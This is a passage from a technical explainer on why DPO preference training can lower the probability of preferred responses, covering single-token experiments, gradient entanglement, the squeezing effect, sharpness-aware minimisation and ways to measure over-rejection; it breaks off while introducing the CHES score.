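When both answers in a training pair become less likely, other outputs must become more likely. Answers of ordinary length have too many alternatives for researchers to check which ones gained probability. If every answer is a single token, though, the vocabulary contains every alternative, and researchers can check the probability of each one.

### Training on one prompt with one-token answers

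Razin and colleagues ran single-prompt experiments on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They took their prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that express particular traits. Each prompt was a question about whether the model would say a given statement about ends justifying means. They first trained each model to reply with a single word, using one pass of SFT over 1,000 prompts. They then picked one prompt at random and trained on it alone for 100 DPO steps, with one word as the preferred response and another as the dispreferred one. They tried ten prompts for each pair of words and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, which left at least five runs per pair.

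| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Notable gains by words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.69 (from 0.96 to 0.27) | None |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.84 (from 0.85 to 0.01) | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.22 (from 0.99 to 0.77) | None |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.21 (from 0.65 to 0.44) | "yes", "Yeah" |
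| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 (from 0.99 to 0.03) | None |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.59 (from 0.98 to 0.39) | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two words in a pair were opposites, the probability went to variants of the preferred word, such as "yes" in lowercase or with a leading space. Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the two words in the pair had similar meanings.

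These falls are the largest drops between any two steps of a run, and they start from high values that the models reached during DPO. OLMo-1B, for example, gave "Yes" a probability of about 0.09 before DPO, about 0.96 after five steps, and 0.27 after 100 steps, which is still three times the starting value. In four of the six rows, the preferred word was more likely after 100 steps than before DPO. Comparing the model only before and after the run would therefore show no likelihood displacement in those rows, although the preferred word lost a lot of probability during training.

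The shift to opposite meanings was also brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 by step 5, and "Yes" was among the three words that gained the most in all eight stable runs. By step 25, nearly all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a leading space. In the other two models, words with a different meaning were among the top three in only one or two runs per pair, again at step 5. The early steps still matter because ordinary training shows a model each pair only once or a few times.

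The experiment shows that likelihood displacement can occur without several of the causes proposed for it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* lists the SFT phase, limited model capacity and a large number of training examples among the proposed causes. Here an 8-billion-parameter model had only one example to learn, and the preferred word's probability still fell. Without any SFT, the largest falls ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. With IPO, another margin-based loss, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.87.

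### Hidden embeddings and token unembeddings

To explain these results, one has to look at how a model scores the next token. The network first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. The last layer holds a list of the same length for every token $z$ in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding $W_z$. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

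$$\pi_\theta(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{\langle W_z,\, h\rangle}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\langle W_{z'},\, h\rangle}}$$

The hidden embedding depends on the text, while a token's unembedding is the same in every text. Words with related meanings tend to have similar unembeddings.

DPO widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. This gap is $\langle W_+ - W_-, h\rangle$, where $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the two tokens' unembeddings and $h$ is the hidden state. If training can adjust both the unembeddings and $h$, gradient descent moves $W_+$ towards $h$ and $W_-$ away from it, which helps the preferred token. It also moves $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, which changes the score of every token $z$ in the vocabulary by an amount proportional to $\langle W_z, W_+ - W_-\rangle$.

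### What lowers the preferred token and what rises instead

A token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the average, where each token counts in proportion to its probability. Razin and colleagues applied this to the preferred token, for training on a single pair with very small steps. With $p_z$ for the current probability of token $z$, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ for those of the pair, the rate of change is

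$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = c\Big[m - (1-p_+ + p_-)\langle W_+, W_-\rangle - \sum_{z \neq y^+, y^-} p_z \langle W_z, W_+ - W_-\rangle\Big]$$

$$m = (1-p_+)\|W_+\|^2 + p_-\|W_-\|^2 + (1-p_+ + p_-)\|h\|^2$$

The factor $c$ is positive and comes from the slope of the loss. The term $m$ is never negative, so it can only raise the preferred token's probability. A large inner product between the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, which means the two tokens are alike, can outweigh $m$. So can likely tokens whose unembeddings point in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, because these gain score and compete with the preferred token. This is gradient entanglement again, with the inner products written out for one particular set of parameters.

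A second theorem covers every token outside the pair:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi_\theta(z \mid x) = c\,\big[\langle W_z, W_+ - W_-\rangle + k\big]$$

The number $k$ is the same for all these tokens, so the tokens best aligned with $W_+ - W_-$ gain the most log-probability. This direction may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred token. Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels much of what the two words share, including most of the negation, and what remains can point towards "Yes". In every model and word pair that Razin and colleagues checked, the part of $W_+ - W_-$ at right angles to $W_+$ was larger than the part along it.

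Among equally well-aligned tokens, those that are already likely gain the most probability. This fits a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* that the lost probability can move to other non-preferred outputs, particularly those that were already likely.

### A worked example with three words

Suppose that the vocabulary has three words and that each list has two numbers:

- "No" is $(-1, 0.5)$
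- "Never" is $(-1.5, 0.5)$
- "Yes" is $(1, 0.5)$

The first number separates agreement from refusal, and "Never" is a stronger refusal than "No". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction "No" minus "Never", which is $(0.5, 0)$. For each such move, the score of "No" changes by $-0.5$, that of "Never" by $-0.75$ and that of "Yes" by $+0.5$. Starting from a hidden embedding of $(0,0)$, where all three words are equally likely, the probabilities develop like this:

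| Hidden embedding | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (dispreferred) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $(0.5, 0)$ | 22% | 17% | 60% |
| $(1, 0)$ | 11% | 7% | 82% |

The model learns the intended preference, with "No" ending up 1.6 times as likely as "Never", but it mostly answers "Yes".

The table keeps the unembeddings fixed, and training them too could change the outcome. At a hidden embedding of $(0,0)$, the theorem gives a rate of $-0.25$ for "No" (taking $c = 1$), so "No" starts to fall whether or not they are trained. A hidden embedding of $(0,1)$ also makes the three words equally likely, but $\|h\|^2$ then adds 1 to the rate for "No". "No" rises at a rate of 0.75, as does "Yes", and only "Never" falls. So whether the preferred word falls depends on the current hidden embedding as well as on the words themselves.

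### Why frozen hidden embeddings give the opposite result

The falls that Razin and colleagues observed seem to contradict the theorem of Yuan and colleagues that DPO raises the preferred token in single-token pairs. But that theorem covers only training of the last layer, with the hidden embedding held fixed. With $h$ frozen, the move along $W_+ - W_-$ disappears from the equation, along with everything that could lower the preferred token. What remains is

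$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = c\,(1-p_+ + p_-)\,\|h\|^2 \ge 0$$

Razin and colleagues also prove that when there is one pair to learn, updating only the last layer does not lower the preferred token's probability. Their proof does not assume that the model starts with its probability spread evenly over a set of tokens. The preferred token's probability falls because of changes to the hidden embedding, which normal fine-tuning alters.

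A trainable hidden embedding allows probability to fall but doesn't guarantee it, so both theorems are consistent with the GPT-2 sentiment experiment, in which the probability of the single word "Positive" rose.

### Answers with more than one token

A longer answer has one hidden embedding for each position. Write $h^+_k$ for the one from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^-_{k'}$ for its counterpart in the dispreferred response. If the two responses differ from the first token on, Razin and colleagues show that the unembeddings of those first tokens matter as before, and that the bracket also contains

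$$-\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'}\rangle \;+\; \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'}\rangle$$

The first sum compares every position in the preferred response with every position in the dispreferred one. The second compares the positions in the preferred response with each other. The coefficients lie between $-2$ and $2$ and depend on the model's predictions at the two positions.

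A few cases show how the coefficient $\alpha^-$ works when the two hidden embeddings have a positive inner product:

- **The same token comes next in both places.** If the model gives it a probability of 0.6 each time and spreads the remainder thinly, the coefficient is about 0.16. Pushing the token down in the dispreferred response also pushes it down in the preferred one.
- **Different tokens come next, and the model is evenly split between them in both places.** The coefficient is $-0.5$. Pushing down one token raises the other, which helps the preferred response.
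- **Different tokens come next, but the model strongly expected the same third token in both places.** With a probability of 0.9 for that third token, the coefficient is about 0.8. Pushing down the dispreferred token strengthens the third token, at the expense of the preferred response.

Razin and colleagues found that on average more than 69% of the coefficients were positive across their three models and two public preference datasets, so similar hidden embeddings usually lower the probability of the preferred response. Setting every coefficient to one gives the CHES score, a simple measure of this similarity.

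Predicting which long answers will gain probability is harder. Razin and colleagues derive a similar formula for any other answer, but the signs of its coefficients vary, and they could not say in general which kinds benefit. An answer generally gains from sharing an opening with the preferred response and loses from sharing one with the dispreferred response. The second effect can directly cause over-rejection, because a good answer may begin the same way as a bad one. For whole answers, the clearest evidence of a harmful shift comes from safety training, where Razin and colleagues saw probability move from refusals to compliance with unsafe requests.

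### Influence between training pairs

Real datasets contain thousands of pairs, and an update on one pair can change the answers to other prompts. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues worked out how much a pair $(\tilde x, \tilde y^+, \tilde y^-)$ contributes to the preferred token of another prompt $x$. The contribution is proportional to $a\,\langle h_x, h_{\tilde x}\rangle$, where

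$$a = \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^-] + \pi_\theta(\tilde y^- \mid x) - \pi_\theta(\tilde y^+ \mid x)$$

Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The hidden embeddings of any two prompts in their Persona data had a positive inner product in all three models, so whether the other pair helps or hurts depends on the sign of $a$.

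Two pairs can produce a negative $a$ by contradicting each other, when the preferred token for one prompt is the dispreferred token for the other. Pairs can also interfere without a contradiction. Suppose that "No" is the preferred answer to $x$, while another pair teaches the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.2 on $x$ and "Yes" 0.05, then $a = -0.15$. Training on the other pair makes "Sure" more likely on both prompts, and on $x$ this takes probability from "No".

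Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for such effects with full-length answers. They had ChatGPT-4o write a preferred and a dispreferred response to each of 64 prompts. They then added an independent answer and a version of the preferred response with synonyms, paraphrases or changed punctuation, neither of which was part of any training pair. After a single gradient step, they measured how the likelihood of all four answers had changed.

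When the step used only one pair, its preferred response became more likely and its dispreferred response less likely. The reworded answer also became noticeably more likely, while the likelihood of the independent answer hardly changed. When the step used all the pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues call this "semantic spillover" and suggest it as a potential cause of likelihood displacement, because the update for one answer also affects answers with related meanings.

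The experiment shows fairly clearly that pairs can interfere with each other, since the same preferred responses rose when trained alone. It is weaker evidence that meaning connects them, because the researchers did not compare batches of related prompts with batches of unrelated ones. The joint step, as they write it, adds up the gradients of all the pairs. It can therefore move the parameters much further than a step on one pair, and this may explain some of the difference. They also did not test reworded versions of the dispreferred responses, which would have been a more direct test of over-rejection.

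Kim and colleagues' single-pair result can be consistent with the falls that Razin and colleagues found on single prompts, because Kim and colleagues took only one step. In the 100-step runs, the probability of many of the preferred words rose first and fell later.

### The cost of treating hidden embeddings as free parameters

Razin and colleagues assume in their theorems that training can adjust the hidden embedding of every possible text directly and separately, whereas a real network computes all the embeddings with the same layers. This simplification, the "unconstrained features model", makes the mathematics tractable but leaves out several things that happen in practice.

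In a real network, the hidden embedding needn't move exactly along $W_+ - W_-$, because the layers below may not be able to produce that change, or may produce a different one more easily. Changing those layers for one prompt also changes the hidden embeddings of other prompts. The theorem on multiple pairs covers only influence through the shared unembeddings, so it leaves out possibly most of the spillover that Kim and colleagues measured. Like the gradient entanglement equations, the theorems describe only small steps of plain gradient descent. A negative rate can turn positive a few steps later, as it must have in the runs where the preferred word recovered.

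Whether an idealisation like this is safe depends on what it is used to prove. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) also separates the last layer from the rest of the network and assumes that the rest can produce nearly ideal hidden embeddings. It uses this assumption to find how many dimensions the embeddings need to represent certain distributions, and a limit that holds even for ideal embeddings also holds for real ones. Razin and colleagues need more from their assumption, because they use it to describe how embeddings move during training, which depends on the network. Their theorems are therefore best read as an account of how the preferred response's probability can fall. The main reason to trust them for real networks is that, in tests on ordinary preference data, the CHES score correctly ranked groups of preference pairs by how far the probability of their preferred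 responses fell.

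## How pushing down unlikely answers concentrates probability

Similarity between a preferred and a dispreferred response can explain why both become less likely, but it explains less well why unrelated text does too. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked many kinds of text during DPO, from the training responses to scrambled words, and all of them lost probability. They attribute this to the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an already unlikely output moves probability to the most likely output and away from nearly everything else.

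### What one push does to the scores

The effect arises in the softmax. Suppose that a training step pushes down a single token $y$ and changes only the last layer of the network. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ its current probability, the scores change like this:

$$z_y \to z_y - s\,(1-p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + s\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

The step size $s$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the hidden embedding. The pushed-down token's score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to its own probability.

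Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains the second part intuitively. The probability of $y$ is $e^{z_y}$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Gradient descent reduces this probability by both lowering the numerator and raising the denominator. The most likely token contributes most to the sum, so raising its score is the most effective way to raise the denominator.

A higher score doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because the softmax divides by the new sum. Take four possible tokens and a step of size 1:

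| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Change in score when training pushes down D | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Change in score when training instead pushes down A | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

When training pushes down D, token A gains 0.103 in probability. Only 0.008 of that comes from D, which had little probability to lose. The other 0.095 comes from B and C, which training didn't target. B loses almost a third of its probability even though its score went up, because A's score went up by much more. When training pushes down A, all the other tokens gain probability.

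The push on D is also larger. D's score falls by 0.99 when D is the target, whereas A's falls by only 0.30 when A is the target. Because the model would hardly ever have produced D anyway, the larger update does less to reduce the unwanted answer and more damage elsewhere.

### What is guaranteed and what is only a trend

For any starting distribution and step size, the pushed-down token loses probability because its score falls while no other score does. The most likely of the remaining tokens also always gains probability, because its score rises at least as much as any other.

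Ren and Sutherland prove that the most likely token gains probability, but they state their second guarantee more strongly, saying that the lost probability goes largely to that token. If all the tokens start out equally likely, for instance, the lost probability spreads evenly over the tokens that weren't pushed down.

What happens to the remaining tokens depends on the starting distribution. For a small step, the formula for the scores implies that a token $i$ other than $y$ gains probability exactly when

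$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

The sum of the squared probabilities measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals 1 if one token has all the probability and is close to 0 if many tokens share it. In the example it is 0.538. Pushing down D sets the threshold for gaining probability at 0.528, so only A gains. Pushing down A instead lowers the threshold to −0.162, so every other token gains.

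The trends that Ren and Sutherland describe follow from this inequality. Likely tokens tend to gain probability, and unlikely ones tend to lose it. A more peaked distribution raises the threshold, so fewer tokens gain. For a given degree of concentration, the threshold is also higher when the token being pushed down is less likely. In language models, the threshold is usually high enough that most tokens lose probability, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and a few of them often hold most of the probability.

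Ren and Sutherland saw the same behaviour in a small classifier with 50 classes. When each class had a probability of about 0.02, pushing one down raised the others evenly. They then gave a few classes most of the probability. Pushing down the most likely class moved its probability to three other likely classes and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down a class with a probability of about one in 100,000 sharply raised the most likely class and lowered all the others, including the three that had gained probability before. *Gradient-Gated DPO* also reproduces the effect in a simple classifier, and its remedy is to weaken the push on a dispreferred response once that response is very unlikely.

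### The three factors of a training step

A classifier with one input can't show how an update on one text changes the predictions for another. For this, Ren and Sutherland split the effect of a training step into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(\chi_o)\; \mathcal{K}(\chi_o, \chi_u)\; \mathcal{G}(\chi_u)$$

Here $\chi_u$ is the text used for the update, $\chi_o$ is the text whose predictions one wants to observe, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each text consists of a prompt and an answer. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

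- **$\mathcal{G}$, the gap.** This is the difference between the model's current predictions and the training target. It sets the direction and strength of the push.
- **$\mathcal{K}$, the similarity.** This measures how much a parameter change that alters the scores for $\chi_u$ also alters those for $\chi_o$. Two texts are similar in this sense if their gradients overlap, whatever they mean to a reader.
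- **$\mathcal{A}$, the normalisation.** This turns changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, which have to respect the fact that probabilities add up to one.

Their introductory example uses handwritten digits. Training a network to recognise a 4 also makes it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the two digits look alike and $\mathcal{K}$ is large. The same training step hardly changes its prediction for a digit that looks quite different.

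In DPO, the change is the difference between two such products, one for each response. DPO multiplies both gaps by the weight that shrinks its updates as the margin grows.

The decomposition also separates squeezing from the mechanisms of the last two sections, gradient entanglement and similarity between hidden embeddings, which act mainly through $\mathcal{K}$. Squeezing comes from $\mathcal{G}$, which raises the scores of likely tokens most, and from $\mathcal{A}$, which lowers the probabilities of the other tokens to compensate. It would occur even if the preferred and dispreferred responses had nothing in common.

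To apply the formula over many steps, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative similarity between texts stays fairly stable during training. They could compute $\mathcal{K}$ directly for the digits, but this required too much computation for language models, so there they tracked a lower bound, which stayed fairly stable.

### What rose and what fell during DPO

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen models. They used 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses and of other texts that never appeared as training responses to those prompts. ChatGPT wrote two variants of each response, one with the same meaning in different words and one with a different meaning in the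 same format.

| Text tracked | What happened during DPO |
|---|---|
| Preferred response | Fell, but more slowly than its variants |
| Variants of the preferred response | Fell, but more slowly than the variants of the dispreferred one |
| Dispreferred response | Fell faster than its variants |
| Responses to other prompts, unrelated sentences and scrambled words | Fell |
| Likeliest next token at each position | Average total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 |

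The first three rows fit an account based on similarity. Training makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and it has a weaker effect in the same direction on variants of each. The variants also provide a test that Kim and colleagues did not run, since they reworded only preferred responses. Ren and Sutherland note that both responses in these datasets are often reasonable, so the fall in the variants' probability is a fairly direct case of over-rejection, in which acceptable answers that nobody had labelled became less likely.

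The fall in the probability of unrelated text is harder to attribute to similarity. Scrambled words resemble neither response, yet they lost probability much faster during DPO than during SFT at the same learning rate, so something was lowering the probability of text in general.

The last row shows that probability moved to the model's top-ranked tokens. At each position, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the prompt and the preferred response up to that point, and recorded the log-probability of the token the model ranked first. They then added these values over the response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For a response of 100 tokens, that would mean the top token's typical probability rose from 0.32 to 0.53. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses by less, from −130 to −90.

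The top tokens don't form an answer that the model would write, because the model predicted each one from the preceding part of the preferred response and not from its own earlier predictions. The total therefore measures how peaked the predictions are. Ren found that the total also rose when the preceding text was random words, so the predictions became more peaked even in contexts that training had never used. Ren and Sutherland suspect that this contributes to the repeated phrases that some models produce after DPO.

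The amount of SFT before DPO also mattered. In a set of runs with no SFT, one pass or ten passes, the tracked texts lost probability faster after ten passes than after one. Ren and Sutherland give two reasons. Long SFT makes the model's predictions more peaked. It also eventually makes the dispreferred responses less likely, so DPO then pushes down tokens that are already very unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland found that dispreferred responses gained probability early in SFT because they resembled the preferred ones, then lost it as the model concentrated on the exact training responses. The early rise matches Pang and colleagues' finding that SFT on correct solutions also raised the probability of wrong ones, while the later fall fits the second reason. Ren and Sutherland's runs don't separate this fall from the increase in peakedness, since longer SFT brings both.

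These experiments are better evidence for the squeezing effect than a fall in the preferred response's probability alone would be, because they also track text that should become less likely only if training lowers probabilities generally, and they measure concentration directly. However, they are small by current standards, and eight passes over the training data is a lot for DPO. Yuan and colleagues found that log-probabilities fell after a single pass with larger models, but they did not track the most likely tokens.

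### Why off-policy pairs are more exposed

A token is unlikely here if the model assigns much higher probability to other tokens at the same position. The probability of the whole answer is a poor guide, because every long answer has a tiny probability. An answer sampled from the model consists mostly of likely tokens, whereas an answer written by a person or another model contains more unlikely ones. Training therefore pushes down mostly tokens like A when the dispreferred response was sampled from the model, and more tokens like D when it came from another source.

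Suppose that the model samples tokens from its own distribution and training pushes down every sample equally, in small steps. In units of the step size, each push raises the score of token $i$ by $p_i$, and in a fraction $p_i$ of the pushes, token $i$ is the target and loses 1. These changes cancel exactly, so on average no score changes. In real on-policy training they cancel only partially, because training pushes down only the samples that a judge marked as worse. Off-policy data don't provide this balance, because token D could be the target in every pair even though the model would choose it only once in a hundred attempts.

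The exposure also grows during training, since each successful push makes the dispreferred response less likely. DPO's own weighting slows this, but not by much at first. With $\beta = 0.1$, the dispreferred response has become about a million times less likely relative to the preferred one by the time the weighting has cut the updates by 60%. On-policy answers lose their protection in the same way if developers sample them only once.

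Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason why on-policy DPO tends to outperform off-policy DPO. They did not track an on-policy run, because its responses change during training, which makes a fixed set of texts a poor probe. Their more direct evidence is that the most likely tokens gained less probability during DPO when SFT had first raised the probability of both the preferred and dispreferred responses.

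*SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, extends the argument from tokens to whole answers. It concludes that pushing down unlikely answers concentrates probability on the most likely one. The argument treats whole answers as alternatives in a single softmax, a useful simplification that leaves out how they share the network's parameters.

### Why squeezing needs no resemblance between the answers

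The worked example only pushes down one token, but DPO always pushes up another response at the same time. When the preferred and dispreferred tokens follow exactly the same text, pushing up the preferred token changes every score by $-p_i$ and adds 1 to that token's own score. The $-p_i$ terms cancel the $+p_i$ terms from pushing down the dispreferred token, so only the scores of these two tokens change, by equal and opposite amounts.

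With B as the preferred token and D as the dispreferred one, a step of size 1 gives A a probability of 0.523, B 0.407, C 0.067 and D 0.003. The preferred token's probability doubles and the most likely token, A, loses some, so squeezing no longer occurs. This is another form of the last section's frozen-embedding result, and it means squeezing alone can't explain the falls that Razin and colleagues saw in single-token pairs.

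The cancellation stops after the first word where the two responses differ. If the preferred response is "I think so" and the dispreferred one is "I doubt it", the upward push on "think" and the downward push on "doubt" share the context "I", so their general effects cancel. The downward push on "it" comes after "I doubt", and the preferred response has no upward push in that context to offset it. The more differently the network processes "I doubt" and "I think", the more of the squeezing remains.

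Similarity between the two responses therefore strengthens the coupling that directly lowers the preferred response's probability, but it also helps to cancel squeezing. Training on pairs of very different responses may avoid the first problem but not the second. The mechanisms also differ in what gains probability. In Razin and colleagues' account, this depends on which two tokens the pair contains, whereas squeezing favours whatever was already most likely.

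Ren tested whether pushing preferred sequences up and dispreferred ones down still concentrates probability in a tiny model with a 16-token vocabulary that predicts each token from the one before it. Ren drew both kinds of sequence at random, so they had no meaning in common. Training only on preferred sequences flattened the model's predictions. Training on both kinds, with equal lengths and equally strong pushes up and down, made the predictions visibly more peaked.

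Ren argues that upward pushes spread probability out by raising many different tokens, whereas downward pushes on different tokens tend to raise the same few likely ones. These small gains add up over a whole dataset. A preferred response gets a strong upward push from its own training pair, a weaker downward push from the dispreferred response in that pair, and a small downward push from each of the thousands of dispreferred responses to other prompts. Ren argues that these small downward pushes together eventually outweigh the upward one.

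The argument is plausible, but Ren does not estimate how much each group contributes. The argument also brings back some dependence on similarity, because an update on one prompt can affect another only if the network treats their contexts as at least slightly related, so $\mathcal{K}$ can't be zero. Squeezing still doesn't require any particular resemblance between the two responses in a pair.

### Curvature and sharpness-aware minimisation

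*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dynamics in terms of curvature, or how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the scores move in a given direction. The paper keeps Ren and Sutherland's simplified setting, with a fixed hidden embedding and one label to push up or down, and tracks the gap between the predictions and the label.

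They split this gap into components, one for each principal direction of curvature. When training pushes a label down, a step of size $s$ multiplies each component by approximately $1 + s\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. The gap therefore grows fastest in the direction of highest curvature.

In the four-token example, the three curvatures are about 0.33, 0.12 and 0.013. The direction with the highest curvature raises A's score and lowers the others, B's most. A step of size 1 multiplies the component in that direction by about 1.33, and the component in the lowest-curvature direction by only 1.013. In this case, growth along the high-curvature direction means that probability moves from the runners-up to the most likely token.

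Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an existing training method that favours regions where the loss is flat. Before each update, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. It computes the gradient there and then applies that gradient to the original parameters. For a pushed-down label, this changes the growth factor to

$$1 + s\,(\lambda - r\lambda^2)$$

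where $r$ is positive and depends on how far the method moves the parameters. Because the correction contains $\lambda^2$, it acts mostly on the high-curvature directions. With $r = 1$, the largest factor in the example drops from 1.33 to 1.22 and the smallest barely changes.

In their theory, Luo and colleagues represent a downward push as ordinary training with a negative learning rate, and the distance of the preliminary move must then be negative too, because a positive distance makes squeezing worse. Standard DPO code puts the minus sign in the loss and keeps the learning rate positive, so a positive distance is correct in practice. Luo and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the corrected method raises the most likely wrong label no more than ordinary training does. Under further conditions, the pushed-down label also falls no faster than in ordinary training.

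The researchers then tracked response probabilities in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B during DPO. With SAM, the preferred responses became more likely, the dispreferred ones lost probability more slowly, and the model's most confident responses stopped gaining probability. These results are the most direct evidence that SAM reduces squeezing in language models.

Ordinary SAM needs two full gradient computations per step and nearly doubles the training time. Luo and colleagues apply the preliminary move only to the last layer, which adds 2–3%. They compared this cheaper version with plain DPO on several tasks:

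| Model and measure | DPO | DPO with last-layer SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue: wins against the SFT model | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B, dialogue: wins against the preferred responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries: wins against the SFT model | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries: wins against the preferred responses | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard (difficult user requests): win rate | 19.0% | 23.1% |
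| Gemma-2B-IT, harmful requests held out from training: refusal rate | 70.8% | 75.4% |

Before preference training, the Gemma model refused 72.3% of the held-out harmful requests. Plain DPO lowered this rate slightly, and DPO with SAM raised it. SAM also improved every reported score for two other preference losses, SLiC-HF and CPO, on the dialogue, summary and general instruction tests.

The gains depend on how far the preliminary move goes. Luo and colleagues tried three distances in their main experiments. For Pythia-2.8B, only the middle value, $10^{-4}$, beat plain DPO on all four measures in the table. Each of the other two did worse than plain DPO on two measures, and a larger value of $10^{-2}$ did worse on all four. Choosing the best of several settings favours the new method somewhat, and a developer would have to repeat the search for each model and dataset.

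The win rates are also weaker evidence for the curvature account than the probability curves, because SAM often improves generalisation in ordinary supervised learning, where nothing pushes outputs down. On Mistral 7B, SAM reached about the same training loss as the standard optimiser but a lower loss on held-out data, so part of the improvement may have little to do with squeezing. The theory treats each push separately and leaves out the cancellation between paired responses, so it can't predict how much squeezing a given dataset will cause.

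## How over-rejection is measured

### Why loss, margin and accuracy are not enough

Theory can't yet predict how much probability acceptable answers will lose in a particular training run, so developers have to measure it. They usually track the loss, the margin and preference accuracy (the share of pairs where the preferred response has the higher implicit reward). All three can improve while the preferred responses become less likely.

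The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the margin, and accuracy depends only on whether the margin is above zero. Accuracy can therefore reach 100% even if the preferred responses have become less likely. Held-out accuracy measures whether the comparisons the model has learned carry over to new prompts, but it can't detect this drop in likelihood either.

One can also define accuracy without the reference model, as the share of pairs where the trained model gives the preferred response the higher log-probability. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's log-probability from −60 to −63 and the dispreferred one's from −50 to −58. The margin relative to the reference model is now 5, so the pair counts as correct if accuracy uses implicit rewards, but as an error if it uses raw log-probabilities, because the dispreferred response is still likelier. Neither definition shows that both log-probabilities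 fell. Razin and colleagues point to earlier work in which DPO failed to correct rankings like this one, and they treat this failure as a separate problem from likelihood displacement.

A wider gap in likelihood between better and worse answers does not guarantee that the model will produce better answers. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares this gap during training with the model's chance of beating GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Very wide gaps could coincide with a lower chance of winning, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps.

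### Log-probabilities of both responses

The useful check that requires the least computation is to record the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses separately. DPO already computes both to obtain the loss, so recording them on training data adds almost no computation. If a training log contains only implicit rewards, dividing them by $\beta$ gives the change in log-probability since the start of training. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward of −1.2 for the preferred response means that its log-probability has fallen by 12.

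Held-out pairs measure over-rejection better than training pairs, because training directly pushes up the preferred response in each training pair. Ren and Sutherland tracked the same kinds of text for training prompts and test prompts. During SFT, the curves for the preferred responses differed most between the two sets, while the curves for ChatGPT's rewordings of those responses differed less. Logging only training pairs can therefore make preferred responses look safer from suppression than similar answers that the model never trains on.

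The mean change in log-probability can also hide drops in individual responses. If half the preferred responses gain 10 and the other half lose 10, the mean change is zero, so it helps to record the share of responses that fell. Long responses also dominate the mean. If each token's log-probability falls by 0.1, a 300-token response loses 30, while a 30-token response loses only 3. Averaging the change per token removes this effect, but the DPO loss uses the total, so both are worth recording.

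Comparing only the first and last models can miss a fall partway through training. Razin and colleagues reported the largest fall during training for their single-prompt runs, and Ren and Sutherland measured every 25 updates.

These curves show whether likelihood displacement has occurred, but not which answers gained the lost probability or whether those answers are worse.

### The CHES score

Log-probabilities show a drop in the probability of acceptable outputs only after training has begun. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score estimates before training which preference pairs are likely to cause this drop, and computing it takes a single forward pass over the dataset.

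Recall that $h^+_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^-_k$ its counterpart for the dispreferred one. Adding up the embeddings of each response gives

$$S_+ = \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h^+_k, \qquad S_- = \sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|} h^-_k$$

and the score is

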